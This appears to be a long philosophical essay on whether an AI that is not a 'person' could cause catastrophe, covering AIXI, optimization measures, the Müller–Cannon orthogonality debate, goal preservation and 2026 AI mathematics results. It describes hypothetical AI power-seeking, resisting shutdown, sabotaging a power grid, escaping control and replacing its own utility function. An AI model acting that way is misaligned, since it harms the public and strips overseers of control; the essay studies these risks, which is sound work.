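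A theoretical agent that Hutter calls AIXI gets the highest possible score. At every step it considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI never questions its reward, so it is not a person in Deutsch's sense. His objection about uranium doesn't apply to it either, because it considers every hypothesis that a computer could represent. But nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could do everything it requires. A real machine has to ignore nearly all of those hypotheses, which brings back the question of how it would know which ones to keep. AIXI therefore supports the premise that a system can steer events without being a person, but gives little evidence of how well a buildable system could do it.

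The formula has other drawbacks as a measure of danger. No computer can calculate K exactly, so nobody can work out a machine's true score, though Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it on a sample of environments. The real world, the environment we care about most, has only a tiny weight, so a machine that could attack power grids but do little else would get a low score.

### Optimization in bits

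In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, proposed a measure of what a system achieves in a particular case. It starts with a list of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. The number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one, divided by the total number, is the chance of doing at least that well by picking at random. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that chance.

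A row of ten switches, each either up or down, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings, which we assume are equally likely if nobody interferes. Somebody likes four of the settings equally and prefers them to all the rest. If the switches end up in one of those four, the optimization power is log2(1024/4) = log2(256) = 8 bits. A random setting would do as well only once in 256 tries. Reaching a single best setting would take 10 bits, and reaching the better half of the ranking would take one.

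The settings don't have to be equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such proposals, replaces the count with a default probability, which is the chance of an outcome at least as good if the system hadn't acted. If the switches had springs that left them in one of the four good settings half the time anyway, putting them there would count as one bit of optimisation instead of eight.

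An obvious objection is that any result will score highly if we choose the ordering after seeing it. Suppose we flip a coin 30 times and write down the results. The chance of getting exactly that sequence was about one in a billion. If we now rank that sequence above all others, the coin counts as having exerted 30 bits of optimization. By the same method, a landslide would score highly if we ranked the exact arrangement of its fallen rocks first.

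Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal to something is justified only if it makes predictions shorter to state. Stating which 30-flip sequence the coin "wanted" takes 30 bits, the same as reporting the flips, so attributing a goal to the coin shortens nothing. It also doesn't help predict the next 30 flips.

The result can be different for the switches. There are about 46 billion ways to choose four settings out of 1,024, so it takes a little over 35 bits to specify which four somebody is supposed to like. After that, we need only 2 bits instead of 10 to report which of the four has come up, so each result saves 8 bits. Suppose that we keep scrambling the switches and they always return to one of the four settings. After four results we have saved 32 bits, which is less than we used to specify the settings. After five we have saved 40, so the hypothesis makes the whole description shorter.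 This happens sooner if the goal is easy to describe, such as "the last eight switches are up".

Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better explanation without goals. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without mentioning a goal. Talk of goals is useful when we can't predict a system's steps but can predict where it will end up, even if we disturb it along the way. Most of us couldn't predict a chess engine's next move but could confidently predict that we would lose. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a more recent formal measure that can test a system against one known goal or a set of candidate goals, which also limits the freedom to invent a goal after the fact.

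I think these answers deal with the objection, but they have a drawback that Yudkowsky openly accepts: whether it makes sense to call something an optimizer depends partly on what the observer can predict. A mind that could follow every moving part of a human brain would not need to speak of human goals either. But this should not worry anyone who wants to know whether a machine is dangerous, since we are the ones who have to predict it and we can't follow every part.

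More seriously, the number of bits is a poor guide to how dangerous something is. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to check that nobody tricked it. The measure gives it only about one bit, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway. The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a gambler would by default win $0, $10 or $11 with equal probability. A sure $10 gets 0.58 bits, while an even chance of $11 or nothing gets 0.79, although it is worth only $5.50 on average. *Optimisation Measures*, a follow-up to the review, tries to repair such faults and finds that any measure meeting six natural requirements is just expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, in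 another form.

Another commenter pointed out that a village idiot who learned the password to an enormous bank account would have far more optimization power than Einstein. Yudkowsky doesn't equate optimization power, measured in bits, with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". But the example is still useful for the competence reply, because how much a system can bring about depends on its access as well as its ability, and people can give a mediocre machine a great deal of access.

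### Evolution and disease

Formulas can show that competence without personhood is coherent. Defenders of the reply also point to powerful existing processes that nobody would call persons. Natural selection is the best example. Organisms produce offspring with random mutations, and the variants that copy themselves more successfully become more common. Over billions of years, this has produced eyes, wings and the wolf's hunting program that Deutsch admires.

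Natural selection also passes the test about orderings. Biologists can predict that resistant bacteria will spread in a hospital that uses a lot of antibiotics, even when they can't predict which mutation will make them resistant. They can therefore choose the ordering before they see the outcome.

A mindless process can be catastrophic. In the fourteenth century the plague killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population within a few years. Mindless processes can also overcome human opposition. Drug resistance keeps spreading among bacteria, even though doctors understand bacteria and are trying to stop it.

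Evolution and pathogens are limited evidence about AI because neither plans. Natural selection doesn't compare two uncertain courses of action and pick the better one. As a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* puts it, it is "just generating a bunch of random mutations and then some of them die". A bacterium can't anticipate next year's antibiotic. A virus can't plan to sabotage the laboratory developing a vaccine, and it has nothing to gain from the death of its last host. The worry about AI is largely about machines that would do the equivalent of sabotaging the laboratory. Pathogens lack what Carlsmith calls agentic planning and strategic awareness, so they are no evidence that a machine could have both without being a person.

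Success at spreading is also a poor sign of general ability. Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Deutsch could also find some support in the history of disease. People eradicated smallpox because they came to understand how to prevent it, and the virus did not evolve a way around their methods. Evolution has produced only one species that took control of the planet, and on Deutsch's account that species did it by being creative.

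### Harm, catastrophe and permanent control

How much this matters depends on how strong a conclusion one wants to draw. The most modest conclusion is that a system that isn't a person can do great harm. This requires only a powerful system, enough access to the world, and either a fault or a careless or hostile user. The plague shows that non-persons in general can do great harm, and hardly anyone denies that machines can too, not even Deutsch or Searle. Müller and Cannon criticize the standard argument for existential risk for using two notions of intelligence, but they still think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps enough to count as a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

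A bolder claim is that such a system could cause a catastrophe while pursuing a goal. Suppose a company tells a trading program to make money from electricity prices. The program discovers that prices rise when equipment fails, and it finds a way to make equipment fail. When engineers block that method, it finds another. For this to become a catastrophe, the program must be able to reach the grid, find routes its makers didn't foresee, and keep going when people get in its way. It must also do lasting damage before anyone works out what is happening and shuts it down. It doesn't have to be good at everything or prevent people from eventually stopping it. A few days might be enough, because large transformers can take years to replace.

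Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a spectrum of goal-directedness that begins with an ordinary thermostat. Further along is a thermostat that also opens and closes the windows, and at the far end is a system that will do anything to keep your room at 68 degrees, including influencing your culture and building a mining empire. A machine near the thermostat's end might bring about a result reliably in familiar conditions and yet never look for strange new ways to do it. She imagines one that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed reflexes. Today's AI agents at least make and carry out plans, but we can't tell from that alone how far along the spectrum they are. The program that attacks the grid has to be well past the tidying machine, but it need not be anywhere near the system that would build a mining empire.

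The boldest conclusion is that a non-person could permanently take control from humanity. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* sets out three steps that Carlsmith's argument needs after his definition: some capable systems with the wrong goals seek power to achieve them, their combined power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity, and this disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. Critics can reject any of these steps. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, notes that one might even deny the last, for instance by arguing that our successors could be wiser than we are. He himself challenges instrumental convergence, on which leading arguments for power-seeking rely.

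Deutsch's claim that people can out-create a machine is strongest against this conclusion, because the machine would have to be ready in advance for everything people might ever try, which is much harder than surprising a few engineers for a week. But the machine may have ways to avoid that task. Grace's outline of the case for risk includes a route in which AI systems come to control the future by gradually accumulating power and resources. If people handed over that power because the systems were useful, the systems might face little resistance until it was too late to take it back.

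A machine may also need less ability to cause a permanent catastrophe than Deutsch's argument suggests. A paperclip maximizer with no people left to maintain its factories might well get stuck, as he predicts. One with good foresight would predict this and keep people alive for as long as it needed them. But if one without that foresight killed everybody and broke down a year later, humanity would still be extinct, even though the machine had failed at making paperclips.

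## The objection that the reply uses two kinds of intelligence

A paperclip maximizer that kept people alive to maintain its factories would have to understand how factories work, what people want and what they do when they feel threatened. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that a machine could understand all this and never wonder whether paperclips were worth making. They think the usual argument for existential risk from AI looks sound only because the word "intelligence" changes its meaning halfway through.

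Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Conclusion: superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They call premise 1 the singularity claim. Alan Turing similarly wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. The mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis.

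Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if we read them charitably, but the charitable readings differ. People who make the singularity claim imagine something like a human mind, only much better. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines its subject as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal and takes the goal as given. If we write these labels into the argument, it becomes:

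1. People may well build AI with superhuman *general* intelligence, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goal.

The conclusion then doesn't follow, because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. The same mistake occurs with "bank" in this argument: every bank has a vault, and the Thames has two banks, so the Thames has two vaults. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then cover only one part of the machine's mind, and some other part might still rule out a monstrous goal.

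The two philosophers invited readers online to find fault with the paper, and many did. One pointed out that almost everyone who worries about AI believes only that it *could* be out of control, not that it *would* be. The philosophers agreed that this mattered and offered another version of the argument, in which there is an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goal. This version is valid, and deleting the word "superintelligent" would not weaken it. The remaining disagreement is over whether a machine could have a wide enough view of the world to escape human control and still not question its goal.

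### Could a general intelligence keep a bizarre goal?

One way to repair the original argument is to use general intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis then says that a machine with every human mental ability could have more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe, because people reflect on their goals, especially when two of them conflict, and sometimes change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to think it was a poor way to spend a life. A defender would have to hold that a superintelligence couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revisions.

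But this shows only that general intelligence can go together with revising one's goals, and the repair fails only if the two must go together. It also doesn't show where revision leads. One reader imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent. Neither has to change sides, because each acquired his loyalty through history rather than logic. Another reader used the paper's example of an adult playing chess with a young child, who decides that the point is to have fun and lets the child win. A different adult might decide that the point is to teach the child that the world is a hard place, and play to crush her. Both adults have reflected on the game. The authors answered that they assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random, which is a modest assumption but isn't enough to make the results safe.

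Müller and Cannon also consider two assumptions that a defender might add. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would leave a superintelligence nothing to discover by reflecting on its goal. They object that people who warn about AI never state this assumption, and that it would make human extinction a "risk" in one person's ethics and possibly a benefit in another's. The second assumption is that a machine could see that its goal was wrong and not be moved to change it. They think this needs its own defense, and they add that anyone who adopted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That is little problem for a defender who is worried about the danger and not attached to the thesis.

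### How would AlphaGo leave the board?

The competence reply depends on the other repair, which uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. If a machine that only finds means to a given goal could be powerful enough to escape human control, both premises can be true in that sense. Müller and Cannon grant that superhuman instrumental intelligence is possible and say it already exists in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. They ask why AlphaGo isn't an existential risk. AlphaGo can act only on the board, so a better version would only play better Go.

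They contrast it with a story by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about a computer told to maximize its chess performance. The computer realizes it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might go on to study its opponents' psychology, and conclude that the safest course is to take all the energy for itself or kill everyone. It is dangerous because it can leave what Müller and Cannon call the frame of the chess game, the range of things that count as relevant to the problem. But they regard the ability to move between frames as a mark of general intelligence. So they ask why a machine that can reason about its electricity supply would not also realize that winning at chess might not matter, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

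Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, a problem that stays much the same throughout the battle. The general's problem keeps changing, so she has to keep working out what matters, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They say that describing both as "problem solving" misses the difference between working within one frame and navigating many.

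They then imagine a vastly improved program, AlphaGo+++, and list the thoughts it seemingly could and could not have under the argument for existential risk.

| Thoughts the machine is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank. | It is more honorable to win by playing better. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it. |
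| The more of the world I control, the better my chances. | Controlling the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| I should kill all humans, since that would help me win. | Some things are more important than winning at Go. |

Part of the challenge is the factual question of how a machine would ever come to have the thoughts on the left. Müller and Cannon are surely right that no amount of practice at Go would produce them. But developers don't have to start with Go. A system trained on a large share of everything people have written will have learned about bribery and power stations before anyone gives it a task, and AI agents built on such systems have sometimes gone outside the tasks people set them. Müller and Cannon reasonably ask anyone who relies on instrumental intelligence for a detailed account of what the machines we are actually building would do, not just what that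 person imagines doing with the machine's goal.

Even a machine with a wide view might not reach the bottom of the left-hand column. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent may value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause an existential catastrophe. A machine could know that it can't win if someone turns it off without planning to kill everyone.

The rest of the challenge is conceptual. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that had the thoughts on the left would not also have those on the right, and act on them. Their example of the general counts against them. She changes her mind all day about what to attack and what to give up, but every change serves the end of winning the war. She is choosing among instrumental goals, with a wider view than the soldier has. The example would support Müller and Cannon only if she asked whether the war was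 worth winning, and her skill as a commander does not force her to ask that. The adult who lets the child win may not have revised a final goal either, since he probably never wanted to beat a six-year-old for its own sake.

### Considering a thought and acting on it

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered within a few months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal, so he sees no reason to count any aspect as non-instrumental. For example, a paperclip maximizer might study moral philosophy if it had to persuade philosophers to leave it alone.

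He thinks the complaint about the two lists depends on an ambiguity in "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider every thought in the table, because we can. But it won't accept them all, just as it won't accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because greater intelligence makes false beliefs less accessible in the strong sense.

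Häggström applies this to another item on the forbidden list, that killing all humans has negative utility if everything else is equal. To a machine that wants only to win at Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If everything else is equal, including the number of wins, then killing everyone has exactly zero utility and the statement is false. His argument is slightly hasty, because the paper that gives the list states that it sometimes uses "utility" in Jeremy Bentham's sense of pleasure and pain. In that sense, the machine could hardly deny that killing everyone would be a loss.

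His other answer is better. Suppose we replace the vague statement with a definite one, such as that killing all humans would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might well conclude that this is true and still have no reason to act on it, because its goal is to win at Go. It acts only on facts that affect how many games it will win. The distinction between those facts and others follows from its goal, so it isn't arbitrary, and we don't have to imagine a mysterious barrier that keeps ethical thoughts out of the machine's mind.

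One of the readers devised a thought experiment that puts a human in the machine's place. You learn that somebody has locked up all of humanity, including your children, and that everyone you now meet is an unconscious character in a simulation. One room has a Go board. If white wins, the prisoners all go free, and if black wins, they are all tortured forever. You would bribe the character who plays black, and you would resist being switched off. If another character told you that it was more honorable to win by playing better, you would fully understand and keep bribing. This shows that somebody with full human intelligence could act on the left-hand column and disregard the right. But you would do it for your children's sake, so the story can't show that a mind could care this much about Go and nothing else.

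In a later reply, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung puts the same distinction more simply. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, which is compatible with intelligence being closely connected to moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in acting on them. Dung agrees with Müller and Cannon that it could probably reconsider its goal, but thinks it might have no motive to change it.

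Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try out one after another. He compares the machine's single-mindedness with that of a drug addict who robs his mother. The comparison is odd, since many addicts wish they didn't want the drug. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons himself out of. He also allows that humans and machines may simply differ in this respect.

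In slides for a talk, *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*, Müller (2022) also distinguishes real goals from "as-if" goals. A real goal must have subjective value for the agent, and the agent must be aware of it. A self-driving car that turns right at a traffic light has only an as-if goal. Häggström, by contrast, uses "goal" for anything an AI acts to achieve. Müller may be right about what counts as a real goal, but the car turns right either way, and an AI with only an as-if goal of winning at Go could still rob a bank to achieve it.

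### Judging a new goal by the old one

Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to stop people from changing its goal, and Häggström argues that the same reason applies when the machine reflects on the goal itself. If a paperclip maximizer considers preserving ecosystems instead, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would nearly always produce fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

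There are exceptions. In one of his stories, a much more powerful machine captures the maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer obeys because that leads to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an AGI might also change its goals to become better at cooperating or bargaining. But in these cases the machine changes its goal because doing so serves the old one, not for ethical reasons.

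The argument assumes that the machine looks ahead and uses its present goal to judge what it sees. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically what happens when it doesn't. One example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its designer hopes it will use its intelligence to find good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1.

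Whether it types the command depends on how it weighs future scores. In their model, each step counts γ (gamma) times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, so a constant score of u at every step adds up to u / (1 − γ). Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play would earn an average of 0.5 per step.

- If the agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time, honest play is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and the command is worth 1 / 0.1 = 10. It types the command.
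- If it scores the future by its current function, it sees that it would stop trying to win after typing the command. Suppose that it would then earn nothing. It compares 5 with 0 and keeps playing.
- If it doesn't foresee that the command would change its behavior, it expects 5 either way and might type it for no reason.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only when the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means that the agent keeps the goal it started with, even if that goal is terrible. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that several common kinds of learning system don't meet these conditions, including those that learn which actions bring reward without building a model of the world. Whether a goal stays stable therefore depends on how people build the machine, and intelligence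 alone doesn't guarantee it.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. A critic in a forum thread of the same name simplifies one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing the button and wakes up with no interest in the wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has, because on the second day painting the wall is no longer her goal.

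The critic replies that she went wrong when she decided not to press the button, since she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. That seems right, but who wins this argument may not matter for safety. Rhys Southan, who defended the paper in the thread, accepts that preserving a goal usually makes success more likely, and he says he isn't predicting what any AI will do. A machine that chooses whichever option makes a blue wall most likely will press the button, even if not pressing it would also have been rational.

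Much the same applies to an older philosophical argument. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes attempts to show that we have reason to take the means to our ends only if the ends are worth pursuing. If those attempts succeed, AlphaGo+++ may have no reason to bribe anyone, but it could still transfer the money.

### When a wider view unsettles the goal

The question of whether a wider view of the means forces an agent to revise its ends can be put precisely. Take a machine that chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

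expected utility of an action = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Here P is the probability of each outcome and U is its value to the machine. Suppose that U is 1 for a win at Go and 0 for anything else. While the machine considers only moves on the board, its best option is to play well, which wins 60 percent of the time. Then it learns that bribing its opponent would raise its chance of winning to 90 percent, and that breaking off the game to help an opponent who had fallen ill would lower it to 0. It considers all three options, rejects helping, and chooses the bribe. Its list of actions and its estimates of P have changed a great deal, but nothing in the calculation required U to change.

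So a wider view of the means does not logically require new ends. The theoretical agent AIXI, which has the widest possible view and never questions its reward, is an extreme case. When a reader brought up a version of it, the two authors answered that it can't reason about its goals at all. That is true, but their challenge was to show that a system could take in the whole world without reasoning about its goals.

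The calculation does assume that U already has a value for every outcome the machine might think of. A goal learned on a Go board may not specify whether a resignation counts as a win if the machine paid its opponent to resign. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a deeper form of this problem. For example, a machine's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its makers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, its new model of the world may not contain atoms as well-defined objects, so it must translate its goal into the new terms before it can make plans.

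In de Blanc's small worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places in a row. It then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's method matches the old corridor to the new one so that the effects of moving left or right, and what the agent sees, are as similar as possible in both. In the best match that a program found from ten random starting points, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old, and the new middle place is split about evenly between the two old middle places. So the agent should stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But de Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, one could also tell it to stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. He calls his method ad hoc and says it would require too much computation for large models.

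This is the best case for the view that understanding more can disturb an agent's goals, and it requires no moral insight. The old goal may not settle what the new one should be. But the machine in his example is looking for the nearest equivalent of its old goal, so it has no particular reason to arrive at human values. If it guesses badly, it could end up with a goal that its makers didn't want either.

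Totschnig (2019) goes further in *Fully autonomous AI*, arguing that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal as that understanding develops, and so decide for itself what to live by. Deutsch similarly expects AGIs to choose their own goals, but Totschnig does not find this reassuring. He asks how confident we can be that such a machine would choose to respect human beings.

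Others think that intelligence and values were never separate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved by helping organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. That may be true of animals, but intelligence tied to values in this way can still be dangerous to others, as a wolf's is to a rabbit. Machines may also differ from animals. Dung points out that engineers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward, even one as trivial as the score in a video game. He leaves open whether this would still hold for a system that could handle many kinds of complex real-world tasks. If some goals are too simple to train a broadly capable machine on, the orthogonality thesis has more exceptions than Bostrom allowed.

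### Moral truths that would move any machine

Häggström admits that one view of ethics, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, would defeat most of his argument. On this view, there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. If it is true, a paperclip maximizer that became intelligent enough would see that its goal was wrong and give it up.

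He also admits that his defense is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and recognize a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximize paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. But this assumes that a machine can have a final goal that survives any amount of reflection, which is part of what he was trying to show. His answer has the same fault as Deutsch's "I wouldn't call it general", because each man protects his view by refusing to apply a word to the counterexample.

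To assess how likely the Tall Order is, Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics. About 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism, which ties moral judgment to motivation. Dung argues that internalism gives less protection than it seems to. Internalists say that someone who calls killing wrong but is completely unmoved isn't sincerely making a moral judgment. They don't claim that everyone who masters moral theory will behave well. So if a machine told us that killing was wrong and then killed us all to make paperclips, an internalist could say that its moral judgment was insincere. Häggström needs a stronger link, on which understanding the moral truth changes what the machine does.

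Even the full Tall Order might not save us. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a superintelligence that obeyed this morality would turn our matter into something that produced more of it. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't wish to defend that position.

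An intermediate possibility, which Häggström credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, is that a reflecting machine's goals might settle at one of several stable points. Designers couldn't then choose its goal freely, but they could try to start it close to a good one. Although Häggström is skeptical of the Tall Order, he treats it as a reason to lower his estimate of the danger. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 percent.

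### How much reflection a catastrophe leaves time for

Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence. They do not claim to have shown that AI is safe, and they add that they could be wrong and that the stakes justify more work. They concede that instrumental AI might cause a catastrophe, but they see this as a different threat because it involves no general superintelligence, and they think controlling it would be a very different problem.

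That concession covers much of the competence reply. The reply depends only on there being some dangerous combinations of goal and intelligence that people are reasonably likely to build, not on every goal being compatible with every level of intelligence. A trading program that damaged the grid to raise electricity prices would have to take account of transformers as well as price data, but it wouldn't need a view on whether profit was worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon allow that there may be a continuum between strictly instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals, with some widening of frames along the way. A program somewhere in the middle might be able to cause a catastrophe of this kind.

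A machine would need a much wider view to take over permanently, and it might have far longer to think about its goal. But it would have to do that thinking before the damage was done. One reader of the paper imagined a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with supercomputers and proves every possible theorem about Go, then reflects on its goal some 30 million years later and realizes that Go didn't matter.

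## Does causing a catastrophe require creativity?

Suppose engineers find out what the trading program is doing to the grid and cut off its access to the transformers. Deutsch would expect the program to get stuck eventually, because it would need an idea that nobody gave it. Defenders of the competence reply think it might find another way in. This is a factual disagreement about whether a system that is not a person can solve the unforeseen problems it would face if people tried to stop it from causing a catastrophe.

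We have to decide what counts as "not a person" before we look at what a system can do. Otherwise, a critic could reclassify any machine that succeeds as a person. Language models are the obvious test case because companies train them to meet objectives that people set, and neither Deutsch nor the blogger at Deep Dish counted them as persons when they wrote about them.

A problem can be hard for such a system because nobody has ever solved it or because an opponent keeps changing it. It can also be hard because it is difficult to tell whether an attempt has worked, so the system gets little help from its failures. A machine that tried to cause a catastrophe against resistance would probably face all of these difficulties, and the evidence from 2026 is much better on some of them than on others.

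### Theorems that people couldn't prove

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only improvements too small to lower those exponents. Many computer scientists came to assume that nobody could lower them, and used that assumption to build a theory of which other problems were hard.

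Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, that would save about 1 percent of the work if everything else were equal, which is too little to make navigation apps noticeably faster. The result matters because no one had been able to lower these exponents before, and because many other problems that seemed equally stuck now have faster algorithms too.

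Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm that refutes the assumption. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and found further consequences. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

The main idea, as the paper presents it, is fairly simple. Earlier researchers had shown that both problems can be reduced to multiplying two tables of numbers, where only a small share of the entries in the answer matter. Fast multiplication methods compute every entry. The new algorithm takes a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that serve only the unneeded entries. Leaving out these operations gains little with most methods, and the two authors had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed. It works with Coppersmith's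 method because of special properties of an algebraic identity that he borrowed from Arnold Schönhage. So the method and the identity had been in the literature for over forty years, and leading experts had tried something close to the right approach.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is much more famous. It concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed, and it states that every "non-trivial" zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes his statement that he had discovered it "working with Claude". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes another line from the same statement, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". These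 lines describe joint work in which Claude did a great deal, but they don't show who had which idea.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which no human has read through. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers by different programmers had accepted the proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland logged his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. By the end of the month there was a condensed version of 76,000 lines. Researchers at MIT and the University of Waterloo checked that version independently, according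 to 听雨's report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证* (2026).

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces match continuously if their points can be paired up in a way that is continuous in both directions, and they match smoothly if the pairing can also be made smooth in both directions. The conjecture said that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. OpenAI's six papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly.

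To show that a sphere is exotic, mathematicians have to rule out every smooth match. They do this with an invariant, a quantity that must agree whenever two spaces match, so a difference rules out a match. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample and does not cover wider results, such as that there are infinitely many. The lead paper takes a different, partly familiar route. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognized a program that Morrison and two colleagues had developed using a mathematical tool called a lasagna module.

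Another AI result also built on earlier human work. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the model used. Córdoba still said he and his colleague were a little in shock.

These successes come from a much larger number of attempts. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. But the successful attempts were cheap. Leech and his colleagues estimate very roughly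 that each used between $100 and $1,000 of computing.

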